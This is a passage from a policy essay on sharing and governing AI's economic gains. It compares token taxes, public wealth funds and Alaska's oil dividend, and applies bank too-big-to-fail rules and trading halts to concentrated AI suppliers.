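A company could also download an open model and run it on its own computers, so no cloud company would be there to report the use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies, but nobody has built one.

They also consider taxing computing operations, which would be easier to audit. But if engineers halved the computing needed for the same answer, the revenue would halve too, even though the AI replaced just as much human work. A percentage tax on tokens has a similar problem when prices fall. If tokens became 90% cheaper and people used five times as many, the government would collect half as much.

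AI companies would probably pass part of the tax on to customers, and some people on tight budgets would stop using AI. To limit this harm, Irwin and colleagues would phase the tax in only once AI profits become very large. They also want governments to legislate while those governments still have reasons to care about citizens. Parliaments could meet both aims by passing a law now that takes effect when profits reach a set level. Countries would still have to stop companies from playing them off against one another, and the United States has already threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

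### Public ownership and company promises

A government can also own part of AI companies through a public wealth fund, which invests on citizens' behalf. Companies can reduce their taxable profits by moving them abroad, but they have little reason to reduce the value of their shares. However, the public takes on the risk that those shares will fall.

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund through a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, which they would pay in shares (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's shareholder votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. The fund would aim to pay out 5% of its value each year.

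Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) explains why this would be hard to carry out. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, and the bill counts data centres and advanced robotics as AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would have to separate their AI businesses from the rest, which may be impossible when most of their products use AI. Existing shareholders, including ordinary workers' pension funds, would lose half their stake.

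In a survey of Americans, 69% supported transferring half of big AI firms' stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support might fall once people heard how the transfer would affect their pensions.

President Trump has discussed a smaller, voluntary version. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports industry estimates that companies would donate between 1% and 5% of their shares. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), OpenAI has raised the possibility that it and other AI companies would each give 5%. The talks were at a very early stage in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Some investors dismissed the offer as a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. The government may still be tempted, because shares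 in the chipmaker Intel had risen nearly 400% since the government took a 9.9% stake in August 2025.

OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly, in a paper published in April. The paper's other ideas include taxes on automated work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). On the page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". Bao's *An American "AI dividend for all"?* (2026) reports that the South Korean president's policy chief has floated a "citizen dividend" from exceptional AI profits.

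Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework in June, which ties policies to the unemployment rate. When unemployment is about 5%, it recommends investment accounts for all Americans, starting with children, young adults and workers in exposed jobs. The accounts could be partly funded with shares in AI companies. They would do little for someone who loses a job soon, because at a yearly return of 5%, $1,000 grows to only about $1,280 in five years, compared with $4,300 in thirty. For unemployment above historical peaks, Anthropic lists token taxes, AI wealth funds and a basic income as possibilities, but says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went somewhat further the same month. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports his view that a basic income, paid for by AI companies or a higher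 tax on capital gains, could become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but names no amount. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) had already described a more definite promise, in which a company commits in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. The share depends on how large the profit is relative to world output. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion would give away $1 billion, and one with a profit of $2 trillion would give away $209 billion.

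A company can easily promise to share huge profits while they are unlikely, but it may try to escape the promise once they arrive. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it restructured and removed the cap, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. The stake may be worth more than the old arrangement, but the public had no say in the exchange.

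### From revenue to a payment

If AI companies sold $100 billion of services a year to American consumers, a 10% token tax would raise $10 billion, enough to pay each of the country's roughly 340 million people about $29. If the tax reduced sales by 5%, the payment would fall to about $28.

The table compares this with public ownership, assuming that a fund pays out 5% of its value each year. The value of OpenAI's possible contribution comes from American Companies' *OpenAI Proposes 5% Stake for Federal AI Fund*. The values of the larger holdings come from Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half the companies.

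| Source of the money | Yearly total | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% tax on $100 billion of consumer sales | $10 billion | $29 |
| 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $350 billion | $1,029 |

Even the last figure is optimistic. The bill would not let the fund sell its shares, and many fast-growing technology companies pay small dividends or none. If the companies paid out 0.5% of their value each year, each person would receive about $100.

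None of these sums could replace a wage. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. A 10% token tax could raise that much only if consumers spent $41 trillion a year on AI, more than the American economy now produces. A basic income paid for by AI would need far higher taxes, a much larger AI industry, or both.

### How Alaska turns oil into a yearly payment

In the 1970s Alaska's legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million from new oilfields. Voters responded in 1976 by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund to save part of the oil money for future residents and keep it away from politicians. The fund began paying a dividend in 1982.

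1. Oil companies pay the state royalties for oil from its land. At least a quarter goes into the fund.
2. A state-owned corporation invests the money in shares, property and other assets.
3. Under the formula in state law, officials add up the fund's income over five years, take 21% of the total and set aside half of that for dividends.
4. The state divides this money equally among residents who have lived in Alaska for at least a year, including children.

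If the fund earned $12 billion over five years, for example, 21% would be $2.52 billion and half of that would be $1.26 billion. With 630,000 recipients, each would get $2,000.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, report that the dividend was as low as $331 in 1984, usually exceeded $1,000 from 1996, and reached $2,072 in 2015. By then, the dividend depended mostly on financial markets. Oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016. An AI fund could similarly outlast the companies that first paid into it if it invested in other industries.

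### Effects on work and wellbeing

Because nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend, researchers cannot compare recipients with other people in the state. Jones and Marinescu instead used a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states that resembled Alaska before the payments began. As a simplified example, suppose 62% of adults in Utah and 67% in Wyoming had jobs before the payments. A blend of 60% Utah and 40% Wyoming has a rate of 64%, the same as Alaska's. If the blend's rate later rises to 65.4% and Alaska's to 65.5%, the estimated effect of the dividend is 0.1 percentage points.

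The real blend for employment also included Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. It matched Alaska's employment rate from 1977 to 1981 and had a similar mix of ages, education levels and industries. From 1982 to 2014, employment in Alaska was on average just 0.1 percentage points higher than in the blend. Jones and Marinescu then repeated the calculation for other states and starting years, as if each state had introduced a dividend. About 94% of these 1,836 tests produced a larger gap than Alaska's, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

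Part-time work did increase, with the rise concentrated among married women. The share of adults working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, higher than in the comparison states. Some people may have cut their hours, while others may have taken part-time jobs when they otherwise would not have worked.

Jones and Marinescu suggest that employment held up because Alaskans spent the dividend locally, which created jobs. Earlier research on lottery winners implied that the money alone would reduce employment by 1.7 percentage points, while research on local spending implied an increase of 1.0 points. The combined effect would be a fall of 0.7 points, which the Alaskan data cannot exclude because the plausible effects range from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. A large loss of jobs is therefore unlikely, but the study does not prove that the dividend had no effect.

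The finding on part-time work is less secure. *A Replication of Jones & Marinescu (2022)*, by Bacher, Herrera-Rodriguez and colleagues, found a smaller increase, and its estimates for hours and labour force participation changed with the software and method used. Oil prices also collapsed in the 1980s, just as the dividend was getting started, so no blend of other states can fully match Alaska's economy.

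The effects of a couple of thousand dollars a year are also weak evidence of how people would respond to enough money to live on. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that received funding from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tested a much larger payment by giving 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so later differences between the groups probably came from the money.

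Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients of the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work than the comparison group, and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their income was about $1,500 a year lower excluding the payments, but almost $10,000 higher including them. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not end up in better jobs.

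In a companion study, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients' stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the gains faded by the second. Recipients also had more secure access to food at first. They used more medical care, but their physical health did not measurably improve.

The trial shows that larger payments can reduce work somewhat, at least among younger people on low incomes. But it gave money to too few people to stimulate local businesses, as Alaska's dividend may have done, and recipients knew the payments would end after three years. We can't tell from either study what would happen if paid work became scarce. If it did, a small fall in the number of people looking for jobs would do little harm.

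### Alaska's fight over the dividend

Alaska's oil revenue fell sharply after 2014. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980, so many residents were reluctant to pay taxes for public services. They were also reluctant to use money from the Permanent Fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters had opposed spending the fund's earnings on government.

In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend to help close the budget gap, so Alaskans received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and that the governor could veto it. The constitution's protection of the money saved in the fund did not extend to the yearly payment.

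A 2018 law limited how much the state could take from the fund each year to about 5% of the fund's average value. It did not set how to split that money between dividends and public services, and politicians have argued over the split ever since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising to restore the full dividend, then tried to make deep cuts to the state university and other services. The legislature did not follow the old formula. Payments have ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, when they included help with energy costs. They fell back to $1,000 in 2025.

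Alaska has preserved its fund for half a century, partly because residents see a direct benefit from it each autumn. But families could not safely count on the dividend when budgeting. If people relied on an AI dividend for most of their income, a similar veto could leave them unable to pay rent.

### Losing influence over the state

Kulveit and colleagues see people's dependence on government payments as the main danger of sharing AI's gains through the state. A government that no longer needed its people's taxes would already have less reason to look after them, and people without wages would need its payments to live. The government could put pressure on them by withholding money, and they would no longer have work or taxes to withhold in return.

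Redistribution would therefore solve an economic problem by making people rely more on the state just when it had less reason to serve them. Elections could continue, but a government that also had AI to run its offices and police its streets could ignore the results at less risk to itself. Kulveit and colleagues warn that financial support could leave people comfortable but powerless, though they do not argue against providing it.

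Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, which could arise much sooner. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that owning shares would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. When OpenAI's offer became public in July 2026, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. In The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, Republican policy expert Neil Chilson fears a government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that state ownership could lead to mass surveillance, according to Bao. A tax on AI also gives the government some incentive to help AI companies grow, since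 revenue rises with their sales.

### What oil did to democracy

Oil offers the closest test of the larger argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. He suggested this was because oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pays for security forces, and can make a country rich without the education and industrial jobs that help citizens organise.

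Irwin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". Both are high-income countries, and their governments have spent heavily on jobs and services for citizens. They are better examples of the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people live fairly well but have little say in government.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged Ross's conclusion. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it found oil, so comparing it with Denmark reveals little about oil's effect on its government. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and some of their results linked higher resource income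 to more democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross replied that this long view hid an important change. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Many governments then took over their oil industries and began to collect the profit themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980, oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely. If they are right, oil does little political harm until the state controls the income from it, and a state that owned half of its AI industry would have the same kind of control over income from AI.

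Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, reached a more limited conclusion. Looking at changes within countries, they found that oil helped dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them against rival would-be dictators, and that it also increased military spending. Oil had no clear effect on the chance of a dictatorship becoming a democracy.

There is fairly good evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power, but only weak evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy decayed under Hugo Chávez. He had large oil revenues to spend, but the country's institutions had already lost much public trust.

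AI could be worse than oil because oil-rich rulers still need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, while AI may eventually do much of that work. But an AI company's profits are harder for any one government to control, because the company, unlike an oilfield, can at least threaten to move abroad.

### Individual ownership and constitutional rules

One response is to give people shares in their own names, as Anthropic's accounts might. A governor cannot veto a dividend that a company pays directly to its shareholders. But people who need money may sell their shares cheaply. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many people soon sold them for little, which helped a small group gain control of much of the economy. A government can forbid sales, but then it decides when people may use their own property. Small shareholders also have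 little influence over a company unless someone organises their votes.

Constitutional rules can also help protect a dividend, but they have to cover the payments as well as the fund. Alaska's constitution has protected the fund's savings well, but the dividend depended on ordinary law, and politicians now bargain over it every year. Putting the payment formula in a constitution would make the dividend harder to cut, but would also force deeper cuts elsewhere in a bad year. And if a government no longer needed its citizens' cooperation, it might ignore a court that tried to enforce the rule. Kulveit and colleagues' objection therefore applies to constitutional protection too, although that protection could still stop politicians from diverting dividend money to other spending, as they have in Alaska.

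Norway instead puts its oil revenue into a national fund and spends roughly the expected return, about 3% a year, through the ordinary budget. Norwegians receive no dividend and pay high taxes, so the government still depends on their work. A country could copy this while most people have jobs, but it would be harder once AI had eliminated most wages, because people would be paying taxes out of money the state had given them.

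The conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them is easier to reduce. A public fund could hold non-voting shares across the whole stock market instead of large stakes in a few AI companies, so delaying one company's model would make little difference to anyone's dividend. The fund would miss some of the gains if those AI companies outperformed the rest of the market, and the public would give up the control that Sanders wants.

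## Rules for firms too important to fail: banks and markets after 2008

Much of the economy may come to depend on a few AI companies, whoever owns them. Governments faced a similar problem in 2008, when the collapse of a few large financial firms threatened everyone else. They have since made the biggest banks hold more capital, tested them against imaginary recessions, planned for their failure and revised the rules for pausing share trading when prices plunge. Banks are now much stronger, but investors still seem to expect governments to rescue them. When a global bank collapsed in 2023, the authorities did not use its failure plan. British regulators are starting to apply similar rules to technology suppliers. But AI has no agreed equivalent of bank capital, and a backup model may have the same fault as the model it replaces.

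### Who pays when an important firm fails

Suppose a risky strategy earns a bank an extra $1 billion a year but carries a 2% chance of ruin each year. Ruin would cost its shareholders $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The shareholders' expected loss is $0.4 billion a year, which leaves them an expected net gain of $0.6 billion, while the rest of society can expect to lose $4 billion a year. Careful, honest managers could therefore choose this strategy.

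The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking rules, starts from the same reasoning. Its *Global systemically important banks* (2019) adds that an expected government rescue makes the problem worse. Lenders who think taxpayers will repay them have little reason to charge a risky bank more, so the bank can borrow cheaply to take risks.

Firms can also fail together because they resemble one another. Before 2008 many banks held similar investments tied to American mortgages. Each bank might have looked well diversified on its own, but when some had to sell, prices fell, which caused losses at the others and forced more sales.

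Both problems could arise with AI. A company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses loses some fees during an outage, but its customers may lose far more. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike was much smaller than the combined businesses it disrupted.

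Users of the same model can also make the same mistake at the same time. If many investment funds use one model to decide how to respond to bad news, they may all sell the same shares. Selling could be sensible for any single fund, but if they all sell at once, they could cause a crash.

### Capital that rises with importance

Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has published a list of banks whose failure would do worldwide damage. These banks must hold extra capital. Capital is funding from shareholders and past profits, and it can absorb losses without the bank failing to repay anyone.

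The Basel Committee scores each bank on how much damage its failure would do, not on how likely it is to fail. For each indicator, officials divide the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks and multiply by 10,000. They average the results within each of five categories, then average the five category scores.

| Category | What it includes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
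| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms; securities issued | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting | 836.6, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, trading securities, hard-to-value assets | 391.6 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and debts | 62.5 |

The average is 282.5, which rounds to 283. Under the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019), a score from 130 to 229 brings a surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. The surcharge is 1.5% for scores from 230 to 329, 2% from 330 to 429, 2.5% from 430 to 529 and 3.5% from 530. If the invented bank had €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €12 billion of extra capital. A bank that falls short faces limits on its dividends until it rebuilds the buffer.

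The steps are meant to discourage banks from becoming more important. If the invented bank cut its complexity score by about 70%, it would drop to the 1% surcharge and need €4 billion less capital. But a bank in the middle of a step can grow considerably without facing a higher surcharge. Without the cap on the score for dominance in payments, underwriting and safekeeping, the invented bank would score 350 and face a 2% surcharge. The Committee added the cap because this category was affecting scores more than it had intended.

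The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank at 2.5%, and no bank is in the top group. BNP Paribas moved up a group and Japan's MUFG moved down one, mainly because of changes in the banks' own business.

### Stress tests and plans for failure

A surcharge follows a formula based on past data, whereas a stress test estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical crisis. The US Federal Reserve devises a severe recession, with high unemployment and falling property prices, and tests each large bank against it. A bank with $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%. If it would lose $50 billion in the recession, its ratio would fall to 7%, still above the basic minimum of 4.5%. Since 2020, the size of that fall has also helped determine how much capital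 the bank must hold, so a bank with riskier loans needs more.

In the first such test, in 2009, regulators examined 19 banks and required ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion or so. The test helped restore confidence partly because the government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not. Publishing a bank's weaknesses without that promise might have started a run.

Some banks will still fail, so regulators also require plans for "resolution", which means keeping a failed bank's essential services running while investors take the losses. Under the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), listed banks must plan for resolution across the whole group, let senior regulators review the plan, and issue enough shares and special bonds to absorb large losses.

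Suppose a bank has €60 billion of capital and €60 billion of these bonds, and loses €70 billion. The losses wipe out the shareholders and the first €10 billion of the bonds. The authorities then turn the remaining €50 billion of bonds into new shares. The former bondholders now own a bank with €50 billion of capital, and its branches can stay open without taxpayers' money. This is called a bail-in. The possibility of a bail-in gives investors a reason to watch the bank's risks and demand more interest when those risks grow.

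### Did the reforms end the expectation of rescue?

In its final evaluation, the FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, with net benefits for society. It also measured banks' funding advantage, which is how much more cheaply a bank can raise money because investors expect a government to rescue it. If investors expected bail-ins instead, this advantage should shrink.

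Nobody can observe the advantage directly, but the FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021) sets out a three-step method for inferring it from share prices.

1. Researchers calculate how much more investors earn from large financial firms than from the very largest ones. The gap is the reward for holding firms that a government is less likely to save.
2. They estimate how strongly the shares of systemically important banks, and of other large banks, move with this gap, after allowing for other influences on share prices.
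3. They multiply the difference between the two groups by the average gap.

Suppose the gap averages 3% a year. If the shares of other large banks move 0.7 points for each point of the gap, and those of systemically important banks move 0.2 points, the difference is 0.5. The advantage is then 0.5 times 3%, or 1.5 percentage points a year.

Liberty Street Economics' *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), by a New York Fed economist, uses this method and puts the advantage at 1.57% a year before the crisis, 2.37% between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37% afterwards. The advantage fell by a full percentage point from its level before the reforms, but ended only 0.2 points below its level before the crisis. The fall appeared in Europe and the United States but not in Asia.

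Other methods give mixed results. The consultation version of the FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) also compared the cost of insuring important banks' debts against default with the cost for other banks. By this measure, the advantage fell clearly after 2012, but again was not significantly below pre-crisis levels. Bond prices in the European Union showed no advantage for important banks even before the crisis. Low interest rates and other new rules came at the same time, so the FSB did not attribute the whole change to these reforms. The advantage tended to be smaller in countries that had carried out more of the resolution reforms. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though those countries may differ in other ways.

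The pandemic partly tested these rules. Between March and August 2020, the largest banks' estimated advantage over other large banks rose from 0.4% to 1.1%. The advantage remained moderate by historical standards, but its rise suggests investors still thought governments would favour the largest banks in an emergency. The banks absorbed the shock, but enormous public support for their borrowers helped them.

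The evidence on resilience is firmer. Large banks had much more capital than in 2007, and their lending had not changed noticeably compared with the whole banking system's. They remained hard to take apart, averaging more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, thought that too-big-to-fail was "still with us" and that the FSB still undervalued capital. A bank with plenty of capital does not have to sell assets after a loss, which protects other banks as well as its own creditors.

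### The failures of 2023

Few large banks had failed by 2021, so the FSB had to rely on indirect evidence about resolution. Two failures within ten days in 2023 provided direct evidence.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion.

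SVB was not on the global list, and a 2018 law had allowed the Federal Reserve to loosen the rules for banks of its size. The bank had not yet faced the Fed's stress test, but it might well have passed, because the Fed's scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems, but the Fed's own review found that they had been slow to grasp how serious the problems were and too slow to force the bank to fix them.

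The government then guaranteed all of SVB's deposits because it feared runs on other banks, even though SVB was not on any official list of globally important banks. An AI regulator with a list of critical suppliers could similarly leave out a small company whose software is built into many other companies' products.

Credit Suisse was on the list and met its capital requirements almost to the end, but after years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last quarter of 2022 alone. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, but on 19 March 2023 they instead arranged the bank's sale to its rival UBS, with public guarantees and emergency loans. They feared that a bail-in could spread the panic in a week when investors were nervous. The FSB later judged that resolution would have been feasible.

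The plan did give the authorities an alternative and a better understanding of the bank. Investors also took losses. Shareholders received only 3 billion francs, and holders of 16 billion francs of special bonds lost everything. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that the bond write-off was unlawful, and the regulator appealed. But the rescue left Switzerland with one bank whose assets were about twice the size of the national economy. UBS's surcharge is now 1.5%, up from 1% before the takeover. If a large AI provider collapsed, selling it to a competitor over a weekend would be tempting for the same reasons and would leave even fewer providers.

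### Pausing the market

Capital works slowly, but prices can collapse in minutes. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, which Kilian uses to argue for redundancy, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Investigators traced part of the fall to a fund manager's program that was selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures, contracts that track the market's value. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Regulators later also blamed fake orders placed by a London trader.

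The futures exchange's systems then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. A pause can break this kind of feedback loop by giving people time to check whether anything has really happened and to place new orders.

The United States had introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, but the Flash Crash did not trigger them because their thresholds were too high. Regulators lowered the thresholds in 2013. They also introduced price bands for individual shares. Trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016.

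| | United States since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 7% fall, 15-minute halt | 5% move, 15-minute halt |
| Second threshold | 13% fall, 15-minute halt | 7% move, closed for the day |
| Third threshold | 20% fall, closed for the day | None |

China's rule stopped trading on its first day, 4 January. On 7 January shares fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening, and when trading resumed the fall reached 7% in a couple of minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who fear that the market is about to close rush to sell, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Investors had good reason to hurry because only two percentage points separated the first halt from closure. But Chinese shares were already under pressure and fell heavily again the following week without the rule, so the halts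 did not cause the whole decline.

The American halts took effect on four days in March 2020, each time at the first threshold. On three of those days the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but it never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and brokers concluded that the halts had calmed trading without a significant magnet effect. The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the halts covered the whole market, leaving no unaffected shares for comparison, and the Federal Reserve was also intervening on a huge scale that month.

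Pausing one part of a connected system can cause trouble elsewhere. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered more than a thousand trading halts in individual shares and funds. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, so some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings.

### Applying the rules to AI suppliers

Britain has moved towards treating technology suppliers as it treats important banks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a November 2024 survey in which about three-quarters of British financial firms already used AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, said that reliance on a few suppliers of models and computing could be a source of such threats. It also worried that AI could lead firms to trade in similar ways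 during a crisis.

A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. The financial regulators' rules, which took effect in January 2025, require the supplier to test how it would cope with severe disruption and to report serious incidents to the regulators. The banks remain responsible for their own services. As late as July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated. The European Union, which has a similar scheme, named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

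The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on advanced AI in May 2026. It mostly concerns cyberattacks, because the authorities judge that leading models already exceed a skilled practitioner's abilities in this field. They want firms to fix weaknesses faster, with automation where appropriate, and to manage the operational risks of doing so, such as those shown by CrowdStrike's update. The statement adds no new requirements and does little about dependence on a single AI provider.

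Existing rules require British financial firms to set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and to stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby proposes that firms list every AI system that supports such a service and ask what would happen without it. A firm might switch to another model, fall back on staff or simpler software, or have no alternative. If an essential service has no alternative to its AI system, it needs the board's attention, an exit plan and, where possible, a redesign that makes the AI replaceable.

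Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". For example, a bank might receive 10,000 customer queries a day and employ 200 staff who can each answer 50. If an AI assistant takes over 8,000 of the queries, the bank might cut its staff to 60. If the assistant then fails, the remaining staff can answer only 3,000 queries a day, leaving 7,000 unanswered. The continuity plan may still list "return to human agents" as the fallback. Each further staff cut weakens that fallback, and only a rehearsal would reveal that it no longer works.

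Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends that governments draft crisis plans in advance, and suggests extending the FSB's arrangements for coordinating in a crisis to financial shocks involving AI. It also wants AI developers to build in "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon. These have little in common with the trading halts of the same name, which stop many users at once even though each may be behaving reasonably. A pause on automated trades or payments when many AI agents begin to act alike would be closer to a trading halt.

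### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank capital is useful because money can cover almost any loss, whether from bad mortgages, fraud or a war. It also gives regulators in different countries a common measure. Beissinger, Corrias and Erik note in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* that minimum requirements are consistent worldwide, although countries add different buffers. AI has no equivalent. A cash reserve could compensate a provider's customers, but it could not do the work they relied on the AI for, such as approving loans or answering calls. Spare computing capacity would help in an outage, but not when a model gives wrong answers.

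Spare capacity is still probably the nearest equivalent. If three providers serve 60%, 30% and 10% of the market and the largest fails, the other two must together handle two and a half times their usual work, which they could not do with chips already running near their limit. Each customer might have tested its fallback successfully when demand was low, but all the fallbacks could still fail when everyone needed them at once.

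Regulators could give AI providers an incentive like the one in the bank surcharge without requiring them to hold extra capital. For example, they could charge a provider more for each essential service that relied on it and had no working alternative, which would give the provider a reason to make switching easier. They would have to change the bank scoring formula, because it caps the score for substitutability, which may matter most for AI. The formula also measures each firm's share of a total, so if every provider became twice as important to the economy, none of their scores would rise.

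Switching providers may not help if the second has the same fault. Two AI companies may rent computers from the same cloud company, train on much of the same text and be vulnerable to the same attack. Suppose each of two providers is down on 1% of days. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a fifth of each provider's failures come from a shared cause, both will be down on roughly one day in 500. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout of AI companies and argued that other developers would take the place of any that failed. Other developers may be able to do that when one company goes bankrupt, but they are much less likely to manage it when the failure comes from a flaw they all share.

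AI can also fail while it keeps running, which makes the failure harder to spot than a bank run or a fall in share prices, which exchanges track continuously. Shelby warns that a lending model can slowly lose accuracy while still replying on time, so monitoring only for outages will miss the problem. Shelby would set limits for errors as well as downtime and regularly test the model on cases with known answers. Customers who use a model over the internet may struggle to do this because the provider can change it without telling them. Regulators would also need staff who can judge the results.

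Halting an AI service is also more disruptive than halting trading. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a hospital or a payment system may not be able to wait for its software. A safe pause therefore depends on a working fallback. Regulators could test fallbacks by having the largest banks stop using the same AI provider on the same day, with plenty of warning and at a quiet time of year. A joint test could reveal that the banks have all chosen the same backup, which a bank rehearsing alone cannot discover, although it would learn whether its own staff can cope.

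## Agreements to slow a race: the Montreal Protocol, arms treaties and the 2026 AI accord

A financial regulator can order every bank in its country to hold more capital, so a careful bank need not lose business to a reckless one. AI companies compete across borders, and no authority can give all of them such an order. They or their governments have to agree to be careful and trust one another to keep the agreement.

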